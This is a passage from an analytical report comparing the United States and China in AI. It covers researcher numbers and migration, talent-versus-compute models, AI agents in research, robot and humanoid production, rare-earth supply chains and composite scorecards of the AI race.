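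Papers are also a poor guide to the engineering that frontier models require. ARI names four important roles: research scientists, who look for new methods; research engineers, who build the software for experiments; data centre engineers, who make thousands of chips work together; and product engineers, who turn models into services. Someone could be among the world's best at keeping a large training run going and never write a paper. ARI found little reliable data on how the two countries compare in data centre and product engineering.

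China's researchers are younger on average. According to The Economist, 47% of the Chinese researchers in Digital Science's count are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Without students, China would have about 27,000 researchers and the United States about 10,000, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1 instead of 3.6 to 1. The students are still an advantage for later years, and many more will follow. ARI cites a projection that China would award 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, against about 40,000 in America.

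### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

American laboratories depend heavily on people who studied in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Economist puts the share at about 35% in 2025, the same as the share with an American first degree. The magazine also found that 15% of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list included designers, marketing staff and managers, so the share among researchers may be higher.

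If all of these researchers moved to China, the American share of leading AI researchers would fall from 34% to about 22%, and the Chinese share would rise from 41% to about 53%. Nothing close to that has happened. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-trained researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could differ by several points, and is probably between 79% and 92%. The 87% figure is close to the historical norm. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a study, using data through 2018, which found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years.

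A retention rate of 87% counts every researcher equally, so it understates the loss if the people who leave are unusually able. A few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten who returned, Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI. Two others took senior posts at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

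The sample also excludes anyone who reached America after 2019. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had gone home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. More Chinese students also never leave the country. Among those in the newspaper's 2025 sample who began their studies in China, three-fifths continued them there. America is keeping most of the Chinese researchers it already has but attracting fewer new ones, and that decline will take years to show fully in the number who work there.

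DeepSeek is the best-known example of a laboratory built on researchers who trained in China. A Hoover Institution study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), traced the careers of 356 people who worked on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had held an American affiliation, and most of them are now in China.

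These numbers don't support the strongest claims about home-grown talent. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China and argues that culture and institutions matter more than chips or subsidies. The Economist claims more narrowly that none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree, which could be true even though some had worked or visited abroad. But only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have had purely Chinese careers, a smaller share than among all the authors. Foreign experience may therefore be more common among the people DeepSeek relies on most.

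The researchers with American experience average 4,108 citations each, while the median for the whole group is 681. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few highly cited papers can raise the average a lot but barely change the median.

The Hoover study also found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile contributors ended up in China. That figure does not measure how well America keeps Chinese researchers, because the sample contains only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers. A Tsinghua graduate who spent the same years at Google would not appear in it.

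### What makes researchers move

The United States offers the highest pay at the top of the market. ARI mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for a few researchers, along with Chinese recruitment packages with signing bonuses of more than $400,000. The Economist reports that China's Qiming Plan, a state programme to attract scientists, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Pay at private Chinese companies is improving too. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment study, says better pay is part of what attracts researchers to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

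Researchers also go where they can test their ideas. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, measured by the location of chips delivered since 2022, and slightly fewer leading researchers, so it has about eight times as much compute per leading researcher. This average doesn't reflect the large differences between laboratories or include the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, but it helps explain why many ambitious researchers still prefer America. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that China has nevertheless become more appealing, because its companies now train models close to the frontier, which few did five or ten years ago.

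American visa policy has become less predictable. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. A federal judge struck the fee down in June 2026 after 20 states sued (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and an appeals court refused in July to put that ruling on hold (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Officials then proposed a similar fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*). Trump also extended the original order in September while the court fight continued (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*).

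The $100,000 fee is a minor expense for a frontier laboratory, about the price of two and a half Nvidia B300 chips, but a much heavier burden for a start-up that wants to hire a junior engineer. The uncertainty may do more harm than the fee, since a student choosing a doctoral programme today has to guess what the rules will be in five or six years. The Carnegie Endowment thinks a 2020 order restricting visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers has also kept people away. Ma has called for the order to be repealed.

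Security scrutiny has made some Chinese researchers feel unwelcome. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of indictments of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed, and cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of academics who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. The government has a real interest in preventing espionage, but broad suspicion drives away people who would have strengthened American laboratories.

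China has tried to attract foreign researchers with a new visa for scientists and large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but it has had little success. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample, 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States for every one with an American first degree who worked in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. Employees at fast-growing Chinese companies complain of long hours and fierce competition. Some returnees, who had gone home for good jobs, interesting work and their families, told The Economist that America still has a stronger research environment.

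Fewer AI researchers now move between countries. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 points from 2019. In June 2026, Li, a researcher at Singapore's RSIS, told CNA that famous scientists and founders may still be able to cross borders, but that students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. Visa limits, security reviews and scrutiny of travel all contribute. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li as saying, "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Tacit knowledge is what people learn by working together and rarely write down, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Less movement would slow its spread in both directions, and the country that is behind would probably lose more.

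### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argued in 2025 that a Chinese advantage in talent would not overcome America's advantage in compute. It gave three reasons. New methods leak quickly between companies, so neither country can stay far ahead in methods. If either country does have better methods, it is probably America. And researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding researchers without adding chips speeds up progress less and less.

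To support the third reason, the group modelled what would happen if AI systems increased the number of researchers 1,000-fold while compute stayed the same. In the model, progress sped up only 25-fold. The group concluded that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

That conclusion is too strong if each doubling of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor. Suppose the pace equals *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*), where *L* is the number of researchers and *C* is the amount of compute, both relative to a starting level. If 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast with the same compute, then *a* is ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. Twice as many researchers would then multiply the pace by 1.4, and four times as many would multiply it by 1.9, which would be a noticeable gain for a laboratory.

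America's advantage in compute still outweighs China's advantage in talent. The AI Futures Project assumed that the United States had five times as much compute as China, which, with an exponent of 0.53, makes progress 2.4 times as fast. If China had a talent advantage of two to four times, America would still progress 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as China. China would need more than six times as many researchers as the United States to match its pace.

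The group also assumed that every researcher in the 1,000-fold larger workforce would be as good as the best humans, so the true increase in research ability was more than 1,000-fold. If each did the work of ten average researchers, the same 25-fold result implies an exponent of 0.35, and extra people would count for less.

Company budgets offer another way to estimate the exponent. Under this formula, a company that minimized its costs would divide its spending between researchers and compute in proportion to the two exponents. The AI Futures Project reports that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour and takes this as agreement with its model. But that ratio implies a labour exponent of only 0.14, and 1,000 times as many researchers would then speed up progress less than threefold. OpenAI uses a lot of its compute to serve customers, which explains part of the discrepancy.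 If half goes to research, the ratio is three to one and the exponent is 0.25.

| Basis for the labour exponent | Labour exponent | Pace with 2 to 4 times the researchers | Pace with 5 times the compute | Researchers needed to match 5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model, researchers of average ability | 0.47 | 1.4 to 1.9 | 2.4 | 6 times as many |
| The same model, each researcher worth ten | 0.35 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 2.8 | 20 times as many |
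| OpenAI's spending, with half its compute for research | 0.25 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.3 | 125 times as many |

All three rows assume that doubling both inputs doubles the pace, and that the exponent stays the same regardless of the number of researchers. The second assumption is doubtful. An extra researcher may help a lot when a laboratory has few people for its chips, but the thousandth researcher sharing the same chips may add almost nothing. An average over a 1,000-fold increase could therefore understate the value of the first doubling.

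The size of this effect could change the answer. Suppose the pace equals (0.7*L*^−0.29 + 0.3*C*^−0.29)^(−1/0.29), where *L* is the number of researchers and *C* is compute. Increasing researchers 1,000-fold also raises the pace about 25-fold under this formula, but doubling them raises it 1.6 times, slightly more than the 1.5 times from five times the compute. China could then offset its shortage of chips with only twice as many researchers. OpenAI's spending is evidence against this formula, because a company that believed the formula would spend much more on researchers than on chips. But the 25-fold result alone does not show how much a modest talent advantage matters.

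The advantage also depends on which researchers one counts. China has 1.2 times as many leading researchers, counted by where they work, which would raise its pace by about 9% if the exponent on researchers is 0.47. Digital Science counts all active researchers and finds 3.6 times as many in China, which would multiply its pace by 1.8 with the same exponent. The United States has about seven times as much compute, counted by where it is located, which would multiply its pace by 2.8. The United States is therefore ahead whichever count of researchers one uses, and by a wide margin if a small number of elite researchers make most of the difference.

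National totals leave out how each country organises its people and chips. A thousand good researchers at a university with little compute can't replace a hundred at a laboratory with a great deal of it. The formula also assumes that each country uses only its own discoveries, but the short lag of Chinese models suggests that new methods spread between the two countries within months. An advantage in ideas on either side therefore partly benefits the other.

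Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek ran one of the teams people most often cite as proof of Chinese talent, but in 2024 he did not think talent was enough. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that he said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia takes the opposite view and told an audience that "winning developers is everything". Huang has a commercial interest in that position, since he wants permission to sell chips to Chinese developers.

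The Economist calculates that leading researchers in China could outnumber those in America two to one by 2028 if the ratio grows as quickly over the next three years as it did between 2022 and 2025. Going by the first row of the table, that change would make Chinese progress about 30% faster than with today's numbers.

### What happens when AI does more of the research?

American laboratories now use AI for a large share of their work, but they disagree about how much it has helped. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A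 month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported on 29 November.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. An executive has more reason to emphasise such gains in an interview than in a technical assessment, so the October report deserves more weight. But AI may have become much more useful in the weeks between them.

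Huxiu's figures for OpenAI suggest a larger effect, with agents' daily output per researcher rising from 0.5 to 5.7 working days. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, each researcher and their agents would do about 4.5 times as much as before. With an exponent of 0.47, that would double the pace of research. Google DeepMind's October report gives reason to doubt that agent work is worth that much yet. Agents can write code quickly, but people may still have to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

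As agents improve, a country's supply of research labour will depend more on chips, because agents need compute to run. Suppose each researcher in the United States had agents that together did 5.7 days' work per day, and China, with a seventh of the compute, could run a seventh as many agents in total. If a day of agent work equalled a day of human work, the United States would have 3.3 times as much research labour as China, counting humans and agents together, even though China has 1.2 times as many elite researchers. On Digital Science's count, which gives China 3.6 times as many researchers, the United States would still lead by 1.5 to 1.

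This example probably exaggerates the present American advantage. Few American researchers have as many agents as OpenAI's researchers do, and Chinese chips are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. China could also devote more of its compute to research and less to serving customers. But the United States would still have the advantage unless Chinese agents needed far less compute to do equally good work.

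If agents eventually did nearly all the research, compute would run both the agents and their experiments. Under the simple formula, seven times the compute would then give seven times the pace, instead of 2.8 times, and the number of human researchers would hardly matter.

Until then, AI may reduce the need for junior engineers and make rarer talent more valuable, ARI suggests. One researcher with good judgement could direct hundreds of AI agents, while a person who mainly writes routine code would add little. That would weaken the advantage China gets from its many young graduates and strengthen the case for competing for a few hundred exceptional scientists. Many of these scientists took their first degree in China and now work in the United States.

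## What does China's lead in robots and factories add?

China's robots add little to its position in frontier AI today because they do not relieve its shortage of chips. Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American ones in 2025, but most of these machines repeat fixed programs, which produce almost no useful training data for AI models. The lead would matter much more if AI could do most physical work. Robots could then build more robots, and a country that started with five times as many might stay ahead even if it developed that AI several months later.

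### Installations, stock and density

An industrial robot is usually a mechanical arm that welds, lifts or assembles parts. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, publishes the most widely used count. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, which was 59% of the world total and up 20% from 295,000 the year before. The United States came second with almost 38,500.

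| Measure | Year | China | United States | China relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed | 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | 9 times as many |
| Industrial robots in operation | 2024 | About 2 million | About 400,000 | 5 times as many |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 2024 | 166 | 307 | About half as many |

The American stock in the table is a calculation, which multiplies the density of 307 by a manufacturing workforce of 12.9 million.

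China has 166 robots per 10,000 workers, which ranks it 22nd in the world, according to IFR's revised figure. Many older reports say that China uses more robots per worker than the United States, because IFR used to put China's density at 470. Before the revision, Michael worked out in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* that IFR must have divided China's robots by about 37 million workers, which left out most employees of private companies. Using a Chinese census count of 105 million manufacturing employees in 2023, Michael got a density of 167. The revised figure also contradicts Rhodium Group, which wrote in August that China was about to overtake Singapore as the world leader in robots per worker. Singapore has 818 robots per 10,000 workers.

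China is also catching up with the United States in robot density. Its density rose 17% in 2024, while North America's rose 4%. If China kept to its rate and the United States grew at the North American rate, China would pass the United States around 2029. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that IFR expects Chinese robot installations to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029.

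Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025. Their share fell from 57% in 2024 because their installations grew by 15% while foreign suppliers' grew by 27%. Foreign companies such as ABB and FANUC still dominate the expensive end of the market, where precision matters most.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, so in principle they can work in places designed for people. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely, partly because they rely on manufacturers' own figures. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone.

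Two market research firms give figures in between. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 robots. IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and attributed 95% of them to Chinese makers (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The firms also disagree about Unitree, which IDC credits with roughly 5,000 robots and Counterpoint Research with more than 7,000.

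China clearly leads in every count of humanoid robots. Fortune (2026) reports that AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Sales have kept growing since the summer, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's newer estimate of more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026.

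Few of these robots do productive work. According to IDC, 69% of those shipped in the first half went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 84% a year earlier. Counterpoint Research found that 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode instead reported in August that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" may include renting robots to perform at events, a sizeable business in China.

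The market's revenue is also small. Humanoid makers worldwide took in about $740 million in those six months, roughly 1% of what China spends on AI infrastructure in half a year. IDC expects the market to grow quickly. In April, IDC (2026) forecast shipments of 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and by September it had raised that to more than 750,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

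### Motors, magnets and nearby suppliers

Each joint in a robot contains an actuator, which typically combines a motor, gears and sensors. Rhodium Group describes Chinese companies as the dominant suppliers of actuators, motors, batteries and sensors for humanoids. Much of this industry grew out of the electric vehicle industry. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes for example that the carmaker GAC puts car batteries in its GoMate robot and that XPeng's Iron robot navigates with sensors and software from self-driving cars.

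Nearby suppliers make redesign faster. A robot maker in Shenzhen or Shanghai can replace one company's motor with another's and test the result without waiting for parts from abroad. Rhodium Group thinks the same conditions let DJI, a Shenzhen company, dominate the market for consumer and commercial drones. These conditions also keep prices down. MERICS puts Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, against €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and more than €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas, although the G1 is a small robot that sells mainly to researchers and performers.

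American robots also depend on Chinese suppliers. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Tesla's second-generation Optimus would cost $46,000 to build with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them.

Magnets are the hardest of these parts to replace. A motor small enough for a robot's joint and strong enough to move it needs a neodymium magnet, and nearly all such magnets also contain dysprosium or terbium. China refines almost all the world's supply of both. In October 2025, its commerce ministry announced that companies anywhere would need a Chinese licence to trade a magnet, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of it. China agreed to delay the rule for a year in a trade truce with the United States, but Rhodium Group wrote in August 2026 that Beijing was ready to use such measures again.

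Rhodium Group concludes that China could "short circuit" American and allied production of robots and self-driving vehicles. It doubts that Chinese officials could enforce the magnet rule everywhere, but thinks threatening selected companies might be enough to win concessions. New supplies will arrive slowly because a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop.

These minerals also give China some power over American compute. Chipmaking machines contain neodymium magnets, and AI data centres use large amounts of optical fibre, whose core contains germanium. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium. Cutting off supplies would be risky for China. The United States and its allies could retaliate by withholding chips and chipmaking tools, and other countries would invest more in their own mines and refineries.

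### What Chinese robots need from abroad

China and other countries depend on each other for robot parts. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. A Chinese ranking of competitiveness in motors, gears, screws and sensors gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. But Chinese suppliers are improving quickly. According to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Green Harmonic, based in Suzhou, now makes a type of precision gear for robot joints at about the same quality as the leading foreign companies and for 30% less.

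Chinese companies depend more heavily on American chips and software. Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech and Galbot were among the first customers for Jetson Thor, Nvidia's newest computer for robots. Unitree also trains its robots in Nvidia's simulation software, where a virtual robot can fall thousands of times without damaging a real one. American export controls have mostly not covered these products, because they are poorly suited to training large models in data centres. If the United States restricted them, Chinese robot makers would lose their best on-board computers, but China could respond by cutting off the magnets that American robot makers need.

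### Do working robots produce better AI?

A large number of robots could help a country lead in AI if data from them improved the models that control them. The most promising of these models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce movements. Developers of language models could train on an enormous amount of existing text, but developers of robot models have to create much of their data because no comparable record exists of the forces involved in tasks such as pushing a plug into a socket.

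China is organising this work on a large scale. MERICS describes state-backed training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate data for start-ups. AgiBot runs its own facilities where robots practise in different settings. Chinese factories could later give robots many more tasks to practise.

Most of China's 2 million industrial robots can't contribute much useful training data. A welding arm that repeats the same movement ten thousand times a day records almost the same data each time. Data from humanoid robots is more varied but hard to combine, because about 150 Chinese companies make them with different bodies, sensors and software. A recording of one robot's hand may not help much in training a robot with a different kind of hand.

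American companies still lead in AI models for robots. Google DeepMind introduced the vision-language-action approach with RT-2 and remains a leader with Gemini Robotics, while Nvidia and Figure AI also have strong models. MERICS finds that Chinese teams have made progress on specific skills but lack a general model. Galbot, for instance, built separate models for grasping objects, navigating and working in shops.

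In self-driving cars, an older test of the same idea, making the most vehicles has not been enough to produce the best software. China is the centre of electric car production, yet Chan reports that the industry regards Waymo and Tesla as ahead in self-driving. Experience may still help, since Tesla collects data from a very large number of cars. The example suggests that machines help most when their maker designs them to collect useful data and has the compute to learn from it.

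Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows robots spreading faster than their abilities have improved. AgiBot has deployed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for electronics and car parts, and Galbot has tested a robot on the battery maker CATL's lines. UBTech has raised its 2026 delivery target for its Walker S factory robots to 5,000, from a range of 2,000 to 3,000. These are signs of demand, but they don't measure what the robots can do. UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, and MERICS notes that the robots in impressive videos usually follow a script or are controlled by a human operator.

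It is too early to rule out a benefit from robot data. Companies shipped more humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so most of the world's humanoids have been in use for less than a year. If their data helps, Chinese models should start to do better on unfamiliar tasks in 2027 and 2028. Developers would still need compute to turn the data into better models, and the United States has far more compute.

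### Can factories relieve the shortage of chips?

Strong manufacturing could also speed up the construction of chip plants, power stations and data centres. China would mostly gain more electricity and data centre buildings, which it already has in abundance.

In China, a data centre's hardware costs about five times as much as building the site, so cheaper construction would save little. If robots halved the construction cost, the total cost of the data centre would fall by about 8%.

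Chip plants matter more, but constructing them is not the main obstacle. More welding robots would not give SMIC better lithography machines or help CXMT stack memory dies without defects. A broad industrial base may help over a decade or so, because it trains engineers and gives makers of precision parts more customers. But China still imports most of the precision screws for its robots, and lithography machines need far greater precision.

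Manufacturing currently affects the AI race more through American weakness than through Chinese strength. If electricity becomes the main limit on American AI in 2028 or 2029, one cause will be a lack of factories for electrical transformers and gas turbines. China would then benefit from its lead in manufacturing even if its factories had done nothing to improve its own AI.

### What is AI worth when machines can act on it?

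AI produces more value in a factory if machines can act on its output. Chinese companies have more of these machines, and their open-weight models are good enough for many industrial tasks, so being six to nine months behind the frontier may do them little harm. Rhodium Group thinks these cheap models are well suited to running on devices rather than in large data centres.

The value of humanoids still depends on what they cost and how well they work. MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, which is what a worker costs over two years at 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) a year. The calculation assumes that the robot does as much work as a person. The industrial models that MERICS surveyed cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan.

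The table shows how many years a robot would take to pay for itself if it worked one shift a day and were half as efficient as a person. The figures exclude maintenance and electricity costs. The American wage of $40,000 comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025).

| Robot | Cost | Years to replace the cost of a Chinese worker | Years to replace the cost of an American worker |
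|---|---|---|---|
| Average humanoid shipped in the first half of 2026 | $30,000 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Tesla Optimus with Chinese parts | $46,000 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Tesla Optimus without Chinese parts | $131,000 | 21.8 | 6.6 |

Running the robots for three shifts a day would cut each period to a third. The first row is optimistic because the average humanoid is a small model that could not do most factory jobs.

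Robots save more money in the United States than in China because American wages are higher, so American companies could gain more from each capable humanoid if they could buy it at a Chinese price. If a trade war cut off Chinese parts, Tesla's Optimus would cost nearly three times as much, and much of that gain would disappear.

Military value depends even more on production. An army that uses small drones loses many of them and needs factories to replace them quickly. China's dominance in commercial drones gives it a head start, and MERICS notes China's long record of supporting military robots. Drone software has to be small enough to run on the drone, so a shortage of chips for training frontier models matters less here than in research. Of the ways robotics could affect leadership in AI, military use depends least on China catching up in compute.

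### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect a much larger effect in the future, which Davidson and Hadshar call an "industrial explosion". Once AI can control machines as well as people control their bodies, robots could run the factories that make robots and build more factories as their numbers grow. They would also build more power stations and chip plants, which would provide more compute for AI. Davidson and Hadshar think a country that led in both AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

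They estimate that the first fully automated doubling of the world's robots would take about a year. The most recent doubling, with people doing most of the work, took six years. They reach the one-year estimate in two ways.

American manufacturers' buildings and equipment are worth about twice the value that the manufacturers add each year, so by one estimate, factories that made only more factories and machines would take about two years to reproduce themselves. Constant operation and better management by AI could reduce that to a year or less.

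The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories takes time and money, which raises the estimate to one to two years, but free AI labour would lower it to about one.

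Davidson and Hadshar call their work rough, and elsewhere in the same paper they give "a few years" instead. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry and reaches a similar result, that a fully automated economy would double its output roughly every year. A fair objection, made in a note accompanying *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* by Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, is that such calculations show fast growth to be possible but not how likely it is. Growth like this has not begun. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a pace at which it would double in eight years.

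The starting stock of robots matters because two stocks that double at the same rate stay in the same ratio. If China had five times as many robots as the United States and both stocks doubled every year, China would still have five times as many. The United States could catch up only by starting earlier. With a head start of *h* years and a doubling time of *T* years, its stock would grow by a factor of 2^(*h*/*T*) before China began. The table uses a head start of six to nine months, which matches the current lag of Chinese AI models.

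| Doubling time | Growth of the American stock before China starts | Ratio once both are growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 to 1.3 times | China leads by 3.9 to 4.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 to 1.7 times | China leads by 3.0 to 3.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.0 to 2.8 times | China leads by 1.8 to 2.5 times |
| 3 months | 4 to 8 times | From a Chinese lead of 1.25 times to an American lead of 1.6 times |

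At the doubling time of one year, the United States would need a head start of about 2.3 years to catch up with China. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win industrial dominance.

China's factory workers may matter more at the start than its robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage, before robots can match people, in which AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone's camera and giving each person advice. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. China has 105 million manufacturing employees and the United States about 13 million, so China could gain from this stage before it had any robots that worked as well as people.

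The five-to-one ratio probably overstates China's advantage. Today's robots can't reproduce themselves, and the machines that make motors, tools and metal parts would matter as much as the robots. The United States could also draw on its allies, and Japan alone has about 440,000 industrial robots. If controlling a robot well takes a lot of computing, the country with more chips could also run more of its robots.

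A shortage of a single kind of equipment could slow the whole process, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. Robots need chips, so their number can't keep doubling every year unless chip production keeps up. China would first run short of advanced lithography machines, which it can't yet make, while the United States would run short of motors, magnets and transformers, which it makes in quantities far too small for such growth.

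## Can all these inputs be added up into one score?

The inputs can be added up into one score, but the choice of inputs, scales and weights can change which country comes first. Of five scorecards from the past fourteen months, three put the United States ahead, one puts China ahead by one point, and one gives no overall total. Rhodium Group's scores for eight layers of the AI industry put China ahead if all eight count equally, but the United States ahead if only the four closest to frontier AI count.

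### What the scorecards found

Morgan Stanley has produced two scorecards with opposite results. Zentner (2026), in *Who is leading the global AI race?*, an article for the bank's retail investors, scored the two countries out of 5 on each of six factors. The factors are talent, government policy, private investment, model performance, supply chains and "scaling capacity", which combines computing power, data centres and energy. The United States scored 25 in total and China 22.

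The bank's nine-factor chart gives China 73 points and the United States 72, according to a count that the financial website ZeroHedge published in December. A similar chart in *China's AI Accelerators*, an April note on Chinese chipmakers by Chan, Yu and colleagues, scores each country from 0 to 10 on chip wafers, chip packaging, memory, server systems, optical networking, software, data centre space, power supply and policy support. China's one-point lead out of a possible 90 means little, since changing one score by two points would reverse it.

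The two scorecards differ mostly in what they count. The United States leads by three points in Zentner's article, and two of those points come from private investment. The nine-factor chart leaves out both private investment and researchers, and five of its nine factors are parts of the hardware.

*The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study, assesses capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It finds that the United States has kept its lead through strength in talent and capital. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scores seven dimensions and puts the United States ahead by 68.1 to 59.4. Rhodium Group scores eight layers of the industry, from raw materials to software applications, but does not combine the scores.

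| Scorecard | Date | What it scores | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | October 2025 | Seven dimensions, including research, industry, talent and policy | 10 to 20% each | United States 68.1, China 59.4 |
| Zentner | March 2026 | Six factors | None given (equal in this sum) | United States 25, China 22 |
| BCG | June 2026 | Six enablers, with 19 indicators | Equal within each enabler | United States ahead |
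| Rhodium Group | August 2026 | Eight layers | Equal within each layer | No total |
| Morgan Stanley's nine-factor chart | Summed in December 2026 | Nine factors, mostly hardware | Equal in the sum | China 73, United States 72 |

### How an index turns facts into a score

To build an index, an analyst chooses indicators, converts them to a common scale, decides how much each should count and adds them up. Each step involves a judgement that affects the result.

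BCG measures compute by the total capacity of each country's data centres, on the grounds that comparable figures for AI compute are not public. The United States had more than 50 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and China had 31. These totals include data centres that do ordinary business computing. In a footnote, BCG cites an outside estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China, but the index uses the much smaller gap in data centre capacity.

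The usual way to put an indicator on a common scale is this formula:

score = (value − low) / (high − low)

BCG sets the low point at zero and the high point at the leading country's value, so China, with 31 gigawatts of data centre capacity to the leader's 50, scores about 0.62. Many indices set the low point at the worst performer's value instead. If the index covered only the United States, China and the European Union, which has 12 gigawatts, China's score would be (31 − 12) / (50 − 12), or 0.5. Adding a country with less capacity than the EU would then raise China's score, even though China's capacity had not changed.

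Li and Yin avoid that problem by fixing the high and low points in advance, using international benchmarks or policy goals. Their paper does not list these points and may not use the same ones throughout. East China scores 71.7 out of 100 for technical performance, while the whole country's score works out at 66.5, even though a region should not have better frontier models than the country it belongs to.

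Other scorecards rely on an expert's judgement, which can shrink large differences. Zentner reports that the four biggest American technology companies spend almost six times as much as their Chinese counterparts, but scores private investment at 5 for the United States and 3 for China. If the scores were proportional to spending, China would get less than 1.

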